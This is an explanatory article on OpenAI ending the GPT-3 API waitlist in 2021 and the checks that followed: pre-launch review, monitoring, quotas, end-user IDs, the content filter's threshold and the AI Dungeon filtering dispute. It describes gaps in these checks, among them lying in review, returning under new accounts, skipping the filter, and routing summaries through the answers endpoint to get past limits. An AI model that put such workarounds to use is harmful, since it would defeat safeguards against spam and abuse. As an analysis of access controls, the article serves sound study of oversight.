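# OpenAI's removal of the GPT-3 API waitlist in November 2021 and the safeguards that went with it

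## What OpenAI changed on 18 November 2021, and why it said it could

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts which words should follow a text. The American company OpenAI introduced it in 2020 and let outside developers use it through an API, an interface through which a developer's program sends text to the model and gets text back, while the model stays on OpenAI's servers. For the first seventeen months, developers had to join a waitlist and be approved by OpenAI before they could try the API. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, saying that progress with safeguards had made this possible. Any developer in a supported country could now sign up and start the same day.

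OpenAI stopped requiring people to get its approval before experimenting with the API, a narrower change than some headlines suggested. Developers still needed OpenAI to approve an application before they could offer it to the public, a requirement OpenAI dropped in stages over the following year or so.

### Why there was an API, and why there were two approvals

GPT-3 was huge by the standards of 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before, according to the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce computer code, often after seeing a few examples of the task in the prompt (the text a user sends).

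OpenAI opened the API on 11 June 2020. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were also so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used a download. Finally, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse by cutting off a customer or narrowing the permitted uses. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, which is difficult to prevent once a model is public. Since nobody could predict what people would do with GPT-3, OpenAI thought it safer to start with an API and "broaden access over time". It had therefore planned from the beginning for an opening like the one in November 2021, at a date that would depend on what it learned.

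The API began as a private beta, a trial for selected users. Demand far exceeded supply, and OpenAI had already received tens of thousands of requests for access when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Developers needed one approval to join the beta and another to launch an app. For the second, called pre-launch review, OpenAI examined the finished app before the developer could offer it to end users.

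Pre-launch review catches a careless or harmful product, but it doesn't stop someone who wants GPT-3 to write spam or propaganda for their own use, because that person has no product to launch. They can take the text straight from the API or from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for typing prompts into the model. Before the waitlist was removed, the only approval they needed was to get off it.

### What changed and what stayed

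The announcement by OpenAI (2021) removed the first approval and kept the second.

| | Before 18 November 2021 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the API | Join the waitlist and wait for OpenAI's approval | Sign up and start at once, from a supported country |
| Launching an application | OpenAI must approve it | OpenAI must still approve it |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Content filter for developers | Available | Available, free |
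| Rules on content | Bans on harmful uses such as harassment and spam | The same principle, with a new list of banned kinds of text |
| The model | Stays on OpenAI's servers | Stays on OpenAI's servers |

IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* called it unclear whether OpenAI would still review individual projects, and IT Pro got no reply from the company. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), published the same day, reported that production-scale applications still needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's announcement also said it would review applications before launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* described the change as "private beta to beta", which is more accurate than the article's headline.

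OpenAI offered immediate sign-up only to developers "in supported countries" and linked to a list, but the announcement didn't give the criteria for inclusion. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* reported that Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries missing. James Kobielus, an analyst at the data consultancy TDWI, told AIwire that several state sponsors of terrorism were absent. He wanted to know what the criteria were, who decided, and what would happen if developers in a listed country began abusing the API with their government's support.

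OpenAI did not include the list of supported countries among the improvements that it said justified dropping the waitlist, though AIwire presented the list as part of what made the change possible. It is not obvious what risk the list was meant to reduce, since a developer's country of residence is weak evidence of their intentions. Sanctions law could explain some of the gaps, but that is a guess. In a letter to *Nature*, Wang (2023) asked OpenAI to explain why it excluded some countries from ChatGPT, its later chatbot. In mid-2026 OpenAI still published a list of supported places with no criteria attached.

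### The argument for opening

OpenAI never set out its reasoning step by step. Put together from its statements between 2020 and 2022, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee every misuse of a general text generator, so access should start small and grow as the company learns.
2. OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers, so it can withdraw access when something goes wrong.
3. Since June 2020 OpenAI has improved its models and tools, learned to detect misuse, and found little of it.
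4. Vetting every developer before the first experiment therefore no longer adds enough safety to justify the wait.

Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, gave the clearest version of the first step when he told Axios that there was value in "solving AI safety in practice", and that "we can start when the stakes are low in some sense" and build up tools and organizational capacity from there. The thought is that GPT-3 was weak enough for mistakes to be survivable, and that a company that waited for a more dangerous model before dealing with real users would have to learn under worse conditions. This is a reasonable argument for giving some people access to GPT-3, but it doesn't settle how many people should have it or whether anyone should check them first.

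The second step follows from how an API works, but closing an account does not take back text its owner has already generated. Instant sign-up probably also makes it easier for a banned user to return under another name.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. The announcement named five safeguards: the Instruct models, which follow instructions better, "specialized endpoints for more truthful question-answering", a free content filter, review before launch, and monitoring. It contained no measurements of how well any of them worked. The Instruct models had been on the API since January 2021, and *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), an OpenAI post from that March, already described the other four. By then the API had tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications. OpenAI may well have improved the safeguards between March and November, but it did not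 say by how much.

On the fourth step, the announcement gave no figures on the applicants OpenAI had refused. Without knowing how many there were and why OpenAI had refused them, outsiders could not tell what it was giving up by removing the waitlist.

### The Instruct models

Plain GPT-3 continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to follow instructions in it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same sort, such as to explain gravity or the big bang, while an Instruct model answered that people went to the moon and took pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI said that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page.

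OpenAI published its evidence for these models two months after it ended the waitlist. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a version called InstructGPT, which they made in three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of a larger set of prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally the researchers adjusted the first model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (The waitlist made a small contribution here: some of the prompts came from contractors who worked from the uses that people had described in their applications.)

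Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

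However, a new developer could not use these models in November 2021. Ouyang and colleagues note that the earlier Instruct models on the API had learned from demonstrations alone, without the ranking and the reward model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates that earlier version to January 2021. The company may have replaced it by November, but even the models it made the default in January 2022 differed from those in the study. A footnote to the same post describes their training method as "similar but slightly different". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later pointed out that the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF as the study describes it. OpenAI eventually disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and on outputs that contractors had given top marks.

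The 85% and 21% figures are evidence that the general approach worked, but they are weak evidence about the product of November 2021. The demonstration-only model that the researchers used for comparison is a closer match to that product. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, OpenAI reported a score of 0.206 for that model, 0.224 for GPT-3 and 0.413 for InstructGPT, where higher is better. Training on demonstrations had therefore brought no gain in truthfulness on this one benchmark. A model can score poorly on it and still be much more useful than GPT-3 for other tasks, and OpenAI's November announcement claimed only that the Instruct models followed instructions better. The Instruct models were also optional at that point, and a developer who signed up on the first day got plain GPT-3 by default.

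A model that follows instructions better gives well-meaning developers fewer unpleasant surprises, but it is also more useful to malicious developers, whom the waitlist had existed partly to keep out. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) describes obedience to harmful instructions as perhaps the model's greatest limitation relative to GPT-3. When the prompt told it to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

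### The question-answering endpoint

An endpoint is an address within an API that performs one job. The Answers endpoint was meant for uses such as customer support, where a fluent but wrong answer is worse than no answer. Developers supplied documents such as product guides. OpenAI explained in March 2021 that the endpoint searched these documents for passages relevant to each question and added them to the prompt, which GPT-3 then used to write its reply.

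This approach makes sense because GPT-3 produces likely text without looking anything up, and giving it the right passage means it doesn't have to rely on what it absorbed in training. But the model can still depart from the passage. Ouyang and colleagues measured a 41% rate of made-up information for GPT-3 on tasks where the source text was already in the prompt. They did not test the Answers endpoint, whose format may have kept the model closer to its sources, so their figure is a reason for caution but not an estimate of the endpoint's error rate.

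The closest thing to published evidence in 2021 came from Algolia, a search company and OpenAI customer. Algolia had built a product, also called Answers, that used GPT-3, and OpenAI reported that it reached a precision of 91% or better in tests on 2.1 million news articles. That is somewhat encouraging, but it is a partner's result for its own search product. OpenAI also ran truthfulness tests on a separate system that found its information on the internet. It reported that this system beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA but fell short of humans, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. Those results don't transfer to the Answers endpoint, which drew on whatever the developer gave it. The endpoint also addressed only honest error, since people who intended to deceive didn't have to use it.

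### Confidence in catching misuse

This leaves monitoring as the replacement for the waitlist against malicious users, and OpenAI later said something close to that. In March 2022, it wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that it had dropped the waitlist once it had "more confidence" that it could catch misuse and deal with it. It did not mention better models or more truthful answers as reasons. This rationale is more persuasive than the one from November 2021 because it concerns the risk the waitlist was meant to control.

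Removing the waitlist was also the step for which the public had the least evidence. In November 2021 that evidence was Welinder's remark to Axios, given without a number, that the rate of misuse OpenAI had identified was "really, really low". A low rate of identified misuse could mean that misuse was rare or that OpenAI was missing it. The rate also covered only people who had come through the waitlist. If the vetting had worked at all, they were better behaved than the people about to sign up without it, so their record was an uncertain guide to how the new users would behave. OpenAI had watched tens of thousands of developers by then and knew far more than it published, so its confidence may have been justified. But in March 2022 it was still only "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents, and it conceded that many of the risks of language models remained hard to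 measure.

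## Review of applications before launch and monitoring of users afterwards

OpenAI ended pre-launch review less than a year after it removed the waitlist. From 9 November 2022, developers no longer had to tell OpenAI what they were launching, and the company relied on monitoring how people used the API.

### One application's way through review

As a hypothetical example, the owner of a plant nursery signs up for the GPT-3 API one morning in December 2021 and builds an application that day with two features. One answers customers' questions about plant care from the nursery's leaflets, and the other writes posts for the nursery's social media accounts. She can experiment freely, but she needs OpenAI's approval before the application goes live.

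An application was live if it served API output to more than five people. Colleagues and private beta testers counted towards the five, according to *Going live*, part of a Packt guide for developers. In *Checking on how to publish an app with GPT-3*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user named HT asked about putting a password-protected prototype online for five friends, and OpenAI's staff had no objection. They were stricter in a thread started by a user named Cents, where a developer wanted to use GPT-3 to work out which musicians a public comment was about, without ever showing its output to users directly. The staff said this still counted as going live.

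The nursery owner would next read the usage guidelines, which sorted applications into those OpenAI almost always approved, those it judged case by case and those it disallowed. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, gives an example of each: extracting keywords from a text was safe, writing social media posts was judged case by case, and spam was disallowed. The owner's question-answering feature would probably be approved. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* put a similar application in the "almost-always approvable" group because it answered only from a file its developer had supplied. Such a narrow tool is of little use to a spammer, and OpenAI had explained in 2020 that the applications most open to misuse were those that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked.

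The social media feature is harder to classify. OpenAI had clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, which seems to conflict with Shevlane's example from January 2022. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule, or the rule may have depended on who would be posting and how much. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, told developers that they could find out for certain only by going through the review.

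In its Pre-Launch Review Request, OpenAI asked for a short description of the application and a video of no more than two minutes for each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A developer whose application answers customers' questions about plants might film herself asking why her fern has yellow leaves, and then which plants would poison a neighbour's dog. The developer also had to state how much text a user could type, how long an answer could be, who the users were, and what she had done to reduce risk. OpenAI's suggestions included filtering content, limiting how often people could use the application, having a person check the output, and telling users that an AI had written it. She could reasonably say that customers may type 200 characters, that the content filter checks every answer, and that an employee reads each post before it goes out.

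OpenAI typically replied to pre-launch review requests within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the process at OpenAI, said in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* that its main purpose was safety and that a high-level summary of the system should be enough. OpenAI also tried to give refused developers feedback so they could change the product. If a developer launched without going through the review, OpenAI could revoke their API key without warning and might block their account permanently.

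The review could catch carelessness. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, a developer described testing a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter. It gave good answers about places to visit in Hawaii, then said that using a racist word was not racist. The inappropriate input in the video was meant to expose this kind of failure before the public saw it.

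The review was a much weaker check on anyone prepared to lie. Two days and a short video recorded by the applicant left little room for investigation, and a developer could change the application after approval. Honest developers had trouble too. One contributor to jkane's thread couldn't tell whether borderline applications usually passed. The same contributor noticed that developers might get around the limits on summarizing by submitting the text as a reference document and asking the question-answering endpoint to summarize it. A developer in the chatbot thread complained that a change in the guidelines had ruled out an application halfway through development.

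### How OpenAI dropped the requirement

OpenAI still publishes a changelog at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026). These are the entries that matter most for the review, with what each meant for a developer who wanted to launch.

| Date | Change | To launch, a developer had to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Revised lists of almost always approved and disallowed uses; new content guidelines; "use case guidelines" became "usage guidelines" | Get approval |
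| 9 March 2022 | Guidelines reorganized around "App Review" | Get approval |
| 7 June 2022 | Guidelines reorganized by category of application, with requirements for each | Get approval |
| 25 October 2022 | No more waiting for approval after submission | Submit the application and comply with the policies |
| 9 November 2022 | No more registration of applications | Comply with the policies |

OpenAI first loosened the launch requirement on 25 October 2022, although the simplified App Review form had already made applying less work. Developers could then launch as soon as they submitted a registration form, provided they followed OpenAI's policies and sent end-user IDs, codes that identify which end user made each request. OpenAI would review the application after launch instead of before. On 9 November, it dropped the registration form as well.

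Developers in *New Open AI App Review Process* welcomed the speed, but one worried about spending months on a product only to learn after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Advance review had given honest developers some protection against that. OpenAI ended registration because it believed automated and manual monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

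On 1 March 2023, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported that OpenAI "will remove" its pre-launch review, nearly four months after the changelog's date for the end of registration. OpenAI was probably publicizing a change it had already made. It launched the ChatGPT API that day along with several policies meant to please developers, and its spokesperson spoke of the change as complete, saying that "we've moved" from vetting in advance to detection afterwards. Some form of review may have survived until March for certain developers, but the dated changelog is the better guide to when the general requirement ended.

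The spokesperson told TechCrunch that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process", and that monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year. The high approval rate may mean that review was unnecessary, as it probably was for many applications, but we would also expect a high rate if review worked by deterrence. Developers could read the list of disallowed uses before they built anything, and those OpenAI turned down could fix the problem and try again. OpenAI has not published how many applications changed during review, which we would need to know to separate these explanations.

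If monitoring improved significantly between March 2022 and March 2023, then OpenAI opened sign-up in November 2021 with noticeably weaker monitoring. That decision is easier to defend because OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch at the time, at least those with more than five users.

### How monitoring worked

Shevlane used GPT-3 as an early example of what he calls structured access, in which a developer lets people use an AI system under controls, including monitoring, instead of handing the system over.

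In 2021 OpenAI disclosed little about its monitoring methods. Axios reported only that the company had built automated tools to identify problematic text. By March 2022 OpenAI had its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for content such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a fuller system. Classifiers flagged text that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that they were flagging the right things. Users who repeatedly sent forbidden prompts could get a warning, a suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Staff also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to find new types of abuse. Some of these measures may not have existed in November 2021.

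OpenAI also limited each account's use of the API with a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time, and a quota, which caps the total amount of text. Both matter because spammers could use GPT-3 cheaply. OpenAI measured text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and its review form listed the price of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, as roughly $60 per million tokens. If a short post takes about 100 tokens including the prompt, $100 would buy around 17,000 posts. A quota can stop spam on that scale before anyone has read the posts. It doesn't stop a person who needs only a few harmful texts, and a spammer with several accounts gets several quotas.

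End-user IDs help OpenAI deal with misuse by a single user of an application. Suppose one of the nursery's customers repeatedly gets the plant assistant to write racist stories. Without an ID, OpenAI sees only that the nursery's account is producing racist text, and it must either tolerate this or cut off the nursery. If the application attaches a code unique to the customer to each request, OpenAI can trace the text to one person and tell the nursery which one. The code doesn't have to reveal the customer's identity to OpenAI, which now advises developers to hash a username or email address, converting it into a string that is the same every time but hard to turn back into the original.

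It isn't clear when OpenAI introduced these IDs. The November 2021 announcement mentioned monitoring but not IDs, and the changelog has no entry for them. OpenAI's old review form did not include them among its suggested risk measures, so they were probably not a condition of approval while that form was in use. They were a condition of launch under the registration rules of October 2022. A contributor to a 2025 forum thread, *User body parameter not read when connecting to the chat completions API*, described the feature as more than three years old, which would mean it was introduced in 2022 or earlier. The same person doubted that OpenAI had ever contacted a developer about a particular ID. IDs may therefore have existed as an option when the waitlist ended, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI was relying on them.

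### What OpenAI found

Four months after Welinder said that identified misuse was "really, really low", OpenAI said it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. These statements are compatible. The API had tens of thousands of developers, so if the actors were all developers, they made up between a fraction of one percent and a few percent of the total. If some were end users of other people's applications, the rate was lower still. OpenAI didn't say whether they were developers or end users, or how many it had caught before and after it ended the waitlist. The missing before-and-after numbers matter more here, because comparing them would have been the most direct test of whether open sign-up had increased misuse.

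OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. It also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, which it had either failed to anticipate or not expected to be so common. It admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. For a while, then, OpenAI was monitoring partly for the wrong kinds of misuse. This also supports its case for learning from real use, since a review form written in 2020 would not have included a question about racist role-play.

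OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. The result is plausible, since a spammer or troll can do plenty of damage in 50 words, but OpenAI gave no figures, and the customers it chose for the pilot may have been unusually well behaved. If the finding holds more widely, the maximum output length, which the nursery owner had to state on her form, was less useful to reviewers for judging risk than OpenAI had assumed.

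### What each method can miss

Some problems are almost invisible in API traffic. OpenAI staff told Harish, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, that the company disallowed applications that made users believe a human was replying. A customer service bot's message may read the same whether or not the screen around it says "AI assistant", so a reviewer watching a video of the application can tell the difference, but a classifier given only the message can't. Spam is also hard to detect from the text alone. Welinder told Axios that customers used GPT-3 for "a lot of copywriting", and an advertisement doesn't become spam until somebody sends it to thousands of people who didn't ask for it. OpenAI can see the text being written but not being sent, though heavy volume may give it a clue.

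Review can also catch flaws before they cause harm. Monitoring generally detects bad behaviour only after it has happened, which is a problem if the first mistake is serious, as when a chatbot gives wrong advice to someone having a medical emergency.

A reviewer sees an application once, under conditions its developer has chosen. Monitoring continues after the developer adds a feature or the users differ from those described on the review form. It also covers people who have no application to submit for review, such as a lone propagandist using the Playground.

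Reviewing applications before launch and monitoring users afterwards work better together than either does alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a similar combination for models with dangerous capabilities, in which the developer checks the user's identity and intended use before giving access and then watches for unusual activity. But reviewing every application takes staff time and delays many harmless products. For a model as weak as GPT-3, a reasonable compromise would have been to review only the riskier categories, such as open-ended chatbots and medical tools, and let the rest launch without review. OpenAI's guidelines already sorted applications roughly this way, so it is a little surprising that the company ended registration for all of them at once.

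### The checks OpenAI uses now

As of late 2026, most developers can still launch without review. The end-user ID is now the "safety identifier". OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it for applications whose users interact with a model but does not require it, which is looser than the rule of October 2022.

Developers have a reason to send safety identifiers for their users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organization that repeatedly scores high gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. If the developer sends identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual user instead. It may currently do this for suspicious biological or chemical activity, a more serious concern than any GPT-3 raised. The block works only if the developer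 stops the same person from opening another account, and a developer who is the source of the abuse has no reason to send accurate identifiers.

OpenAI now vets users again before giving them access to some of its models. In April 2025, Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* reported that organizations might need to present a government-issued ID to use the most advanced ones. Dataconomy quoted OpenAI's explanation that "a small minority of developers" intentionally broke its policies. *FAQ*, an unofficial guide on OpenAI's forum, later listed models that unverified users could not use, including the reasoning model o3, an image model and, for new accounts, GPT-5. OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, are vaguer. They say OpenAI "may ask" for proof of identity, business documents or both before it unlocks certain models and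 features, and that developers who fail verification keep their existing access.

Verification is narrower than the old waitlist because it leaves the rest of the API open. It also makes it harder for a banned user to return, since each person can verify only one account or organization. But a spammer with a valid passport can still pass, because verification doesn't check what a developer intends to do.

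Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that let other people use its models directly. It already required approval for national security and law enforcement uses. An application does not need approval just because it runs on an OpenAI model. The nursery could launch its plant assistant today without approval, but it would need approval before reselling open-ended access to the underlying model.

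## The content rules and the content filter

OpenAI's November 2021 content guidelines concerned the text itself, so they also applied to people who used the Playground and had no application for OpenAI to review. OpenAI prohibited users from knowingly generating nine kinds of content, or letting others do so.

| Category | What OpenAI banned |
|---|---|
| Hate | Promoting or expressing hatred of people because of their identity |
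| Harassment | Text meant to bully, threaten or harass someone |
| Violence | Glorifying violence, or celebrating people's suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders |
| Adult | Text meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services (sex education and wellness were exempt) |
| Political | Campaign material and other attempts to influence politics |
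| Spam | Bulk text that nobody asked for |
| Deception | False or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Attempts to produce viruses, ransomware and other harmful software |

Without the word "knowingly," developers would have broken the rules constantly, because GPT-3 often made false statements and sometimes produced abuse that nobody had requested. The categories also varied in strictness. A novelist could describe a murder as long as the scene didn't glorify it, but any depiction of suicide broke the self-harm rule as written.

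OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses. If a filter can't separate a love scene between adults from a story about child abuse, the company has to allow both or ban both. OpenAI said it intended to permit acceptable uses within some categories as its filters improved. Romance novelists lost access to a useful tool partly because the filter was weak. OpenAI had run into the same problem with a game earlier in 2021.

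### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story each time the player types something. Latitude, a small company in Utah, launched it in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most of its customers, but not Latitude, to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

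In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. But AI Dungeon's help page *OpenAI and Filters* says that Latitude became aware of players publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI itself. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see what players published and OpenAI could see what went through the API.

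Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the episode in a 2025 essay for the *New York Times*, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that the game's stories quickly turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions, and that sometimes the player started it and sometimes the AI did. He added that one analysis found over 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd".

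Adler didn't name the analysis, but it was probably by a player who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's private stories. The player's report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), covers 188,000 adventures from four days in April. The player searched what people had typed, but not the AI's replies, for words with only a sexual meaning, and found at least one in 31.4% of the adventures. The figure rose to 46.3% when the search included words that are sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work only in some contexts.

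A single word was enough to put a long adventure in the explicit group, so the 31.4% doesn't mean that nearly a third of the text was explicit. The player considered the figure a lower bound because the word list was incomplete. It is good evidence that sex was one of the main things people used AI Dungeon for, but it doesn't measure how many of the stories involved children.

Latitude says that OpenAI gave it very little time to choose between building its own filters and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. It built its own in a hurry and turned on the test version without telling players. Wired reported complaints that players couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player whose character was a mother said the game had blocked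 her from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude's system also automatically banned some players by mistake.

Many players were angrier about privacy than about the false alarms. Latitude's staff read private stories that the system had flagged, and they might read the player's other stories too if a flag looked correct. One player who found the game therapeutic after childhood sexual abuse told Vice that it was like learning there had been a hidden camera in the bedroom.

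In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text for an OpenAI supplier to help detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. Someone usually has to read the text that users most want to keep private, because training a better classifier requires labelled examples.

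Latitude accepted much of the blame. The data it had used to train its version of the model contained unsafe material, and Latitude said OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. As a result, some players had lost their accounts over text the AI wrote.

In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude reached a compromise, according to Latitude's announcement, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the input to its own models instead of blocking the player, so a false alarm would only slow the reply. OpenAI no longer had to generate the text that its filter rejected, though Latitude's models presumably still produced some of the same erotica. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories that month.

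Adler's essay also gives a different reason for the ban on erotica from the one OpenAI published in November. He wrote that the team was worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. This attachment could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and the team lacked the tools to manage it. The two reasons are compatible, but a better text classifier would address only the one OpenAI published.

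The ban outlasted the API's other restrictions by years. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He defended the plan in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026 (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, investors and staff were concerned about safety, and ChatGPT's estimates of users' ages were wrong more than 10% of the time. The plan still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

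### How the filter worked

OpenAI's content filter was a model on the API that developers could use for free. Like GPT-3, it continued the text it received, but its continuation was a single label: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. A developer's program used it like this:

1. The program takes GPT-3's output, adds the word "Label:" at the end and sends it to the filter as a separate request.
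2. The filter returns a label, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest labels.
3. If the label is 0 or 1, the program accepts it.
4. If the label is 2, the program checks its log-probability. At -0.355 or above, the 2 stands. Below that, the program discards the 2 as a probable false alarm and uses whichever of 0 and 1 is likelier.
5. If the filter returns anything else, or gives no probability for either 0 or 1 when the program needs one, the program treats the text as unsafe.

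These steps come from *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, code that robgon-art put online in July 2021. *OpenAI JS content filter*, by aliyeysides and last updated in April 2022, has the same threshold, so developers were almost certainly using that threshold when the waitlist ended.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so the threshold of -0.355 corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Suppose the filter gives a text a 60% chance of being unsafe, 25% of being sensitive and 15% of being safe. The log-probability of the unsafe label (2) is about -0.51, which is below the threshold, so the text counts as sensitive. The developer may show it to users even though the filter rated it more likely unsafe than not. OpenAI accepted some of these misses to get fewer false alarms.

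The filter still raised false alarms. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, a developer named Osho described asking GPT-3 for nouns related to animals. It produced a list running from bee and mouse to sheep and pig, followed by a remark about Japanese. The filter returned a 2, meaning unsafe, with a log-probability of -0.35437, or a probability of about 70.16%. The threshold is about 70.12%, so the harmless list was labelled unsafe by a margin of 0.04 percentage points.

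The reply from OpenAI's staff got the rule backwards. It told Osho that a 2 counted only if its log-probability was below -0.355, and that the list was therefore "good to go". In fact, a 2 counted if its log-probability was above that threshold, so the filter had rated the list unsafe, even though it was harmless. Osho pointed to OpenAI's sample code, and the correct reading eventually emerged in the thread. The mistake is easy to make with negative numbers, but a developer who followed the first reply would have shown users the texts most confidently labelled unsafe and held back the doubtful ones.

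GPT-3 returned its text whether or not anyone checked it, so developers had to write code that sent the text to the filter and handled anything rated 2. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted to Cosmin in *Other languages and unsafe completions*, generally recommended not showing such text to users. The program could instead request another answer from GPT-3 and test that one.

While pre-launch review lasted, OpenAI could require an application to use the filter. The filter did much less to restrain people who no longer had to pass the waitlist. Someone using the API to write racist abuse for their own use could leave it out. The filter helped developers like the nursery owner, who wanted to keep offensive text away from her customers.

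### How accurate it was

In 2025, Adler said in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that the filter had been "really, really inaccurate". He said it was the best OpenAI had, but far from good enough. He was describing the filter as he found it after joining OpenAI in December 2020. One of his first projects was to recalibrate its thresholds, and he later worked on a new version. The filter of November 2021 was probably better than the one he described, though OpenAI published no error rates for either.

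In *How does the content filter work?*, OpenAI staff told Giada that the company had built the filter to err on the side of caution, and the known mistakes are consistent with that. Cosmin got a warning for harmless Romanian text and wondered whether the cause was the Romanian word for "how", which is spelled like an English sexual term. The filter also had only three labels, so developers couldn't use it to find out which of the nine rules a text might have broken. In November 2021, OpenAI was still testing filters for specific categories with some customers.

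Better data came in August 2022, when OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, a free successor that it described as faster and more accurate. The accompanying technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports the results of having people label random samples of text from real use of OpenAI's models. About 3.4% of the samples had at least one undesired label. Sexual content was the most common, at 1.49%, followed by harassment at 0.55% and violence at 0.48%. Hate made up only 0.17%.

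These figures are rough. The experiment seems to have involved about 6,000 randomly chosen texts, so the figure for hate would come from around ten of them. The 3.4% also measures content, not malicious use. The researchers labelled "I will kill you" as violent even though it might be a line from a novel, and they would not have labelled an innocuous advertisement that somebody meant to send as spam. The samples come from later traffic, so they don't show how common such text was when OpenAI ended the waitlist.

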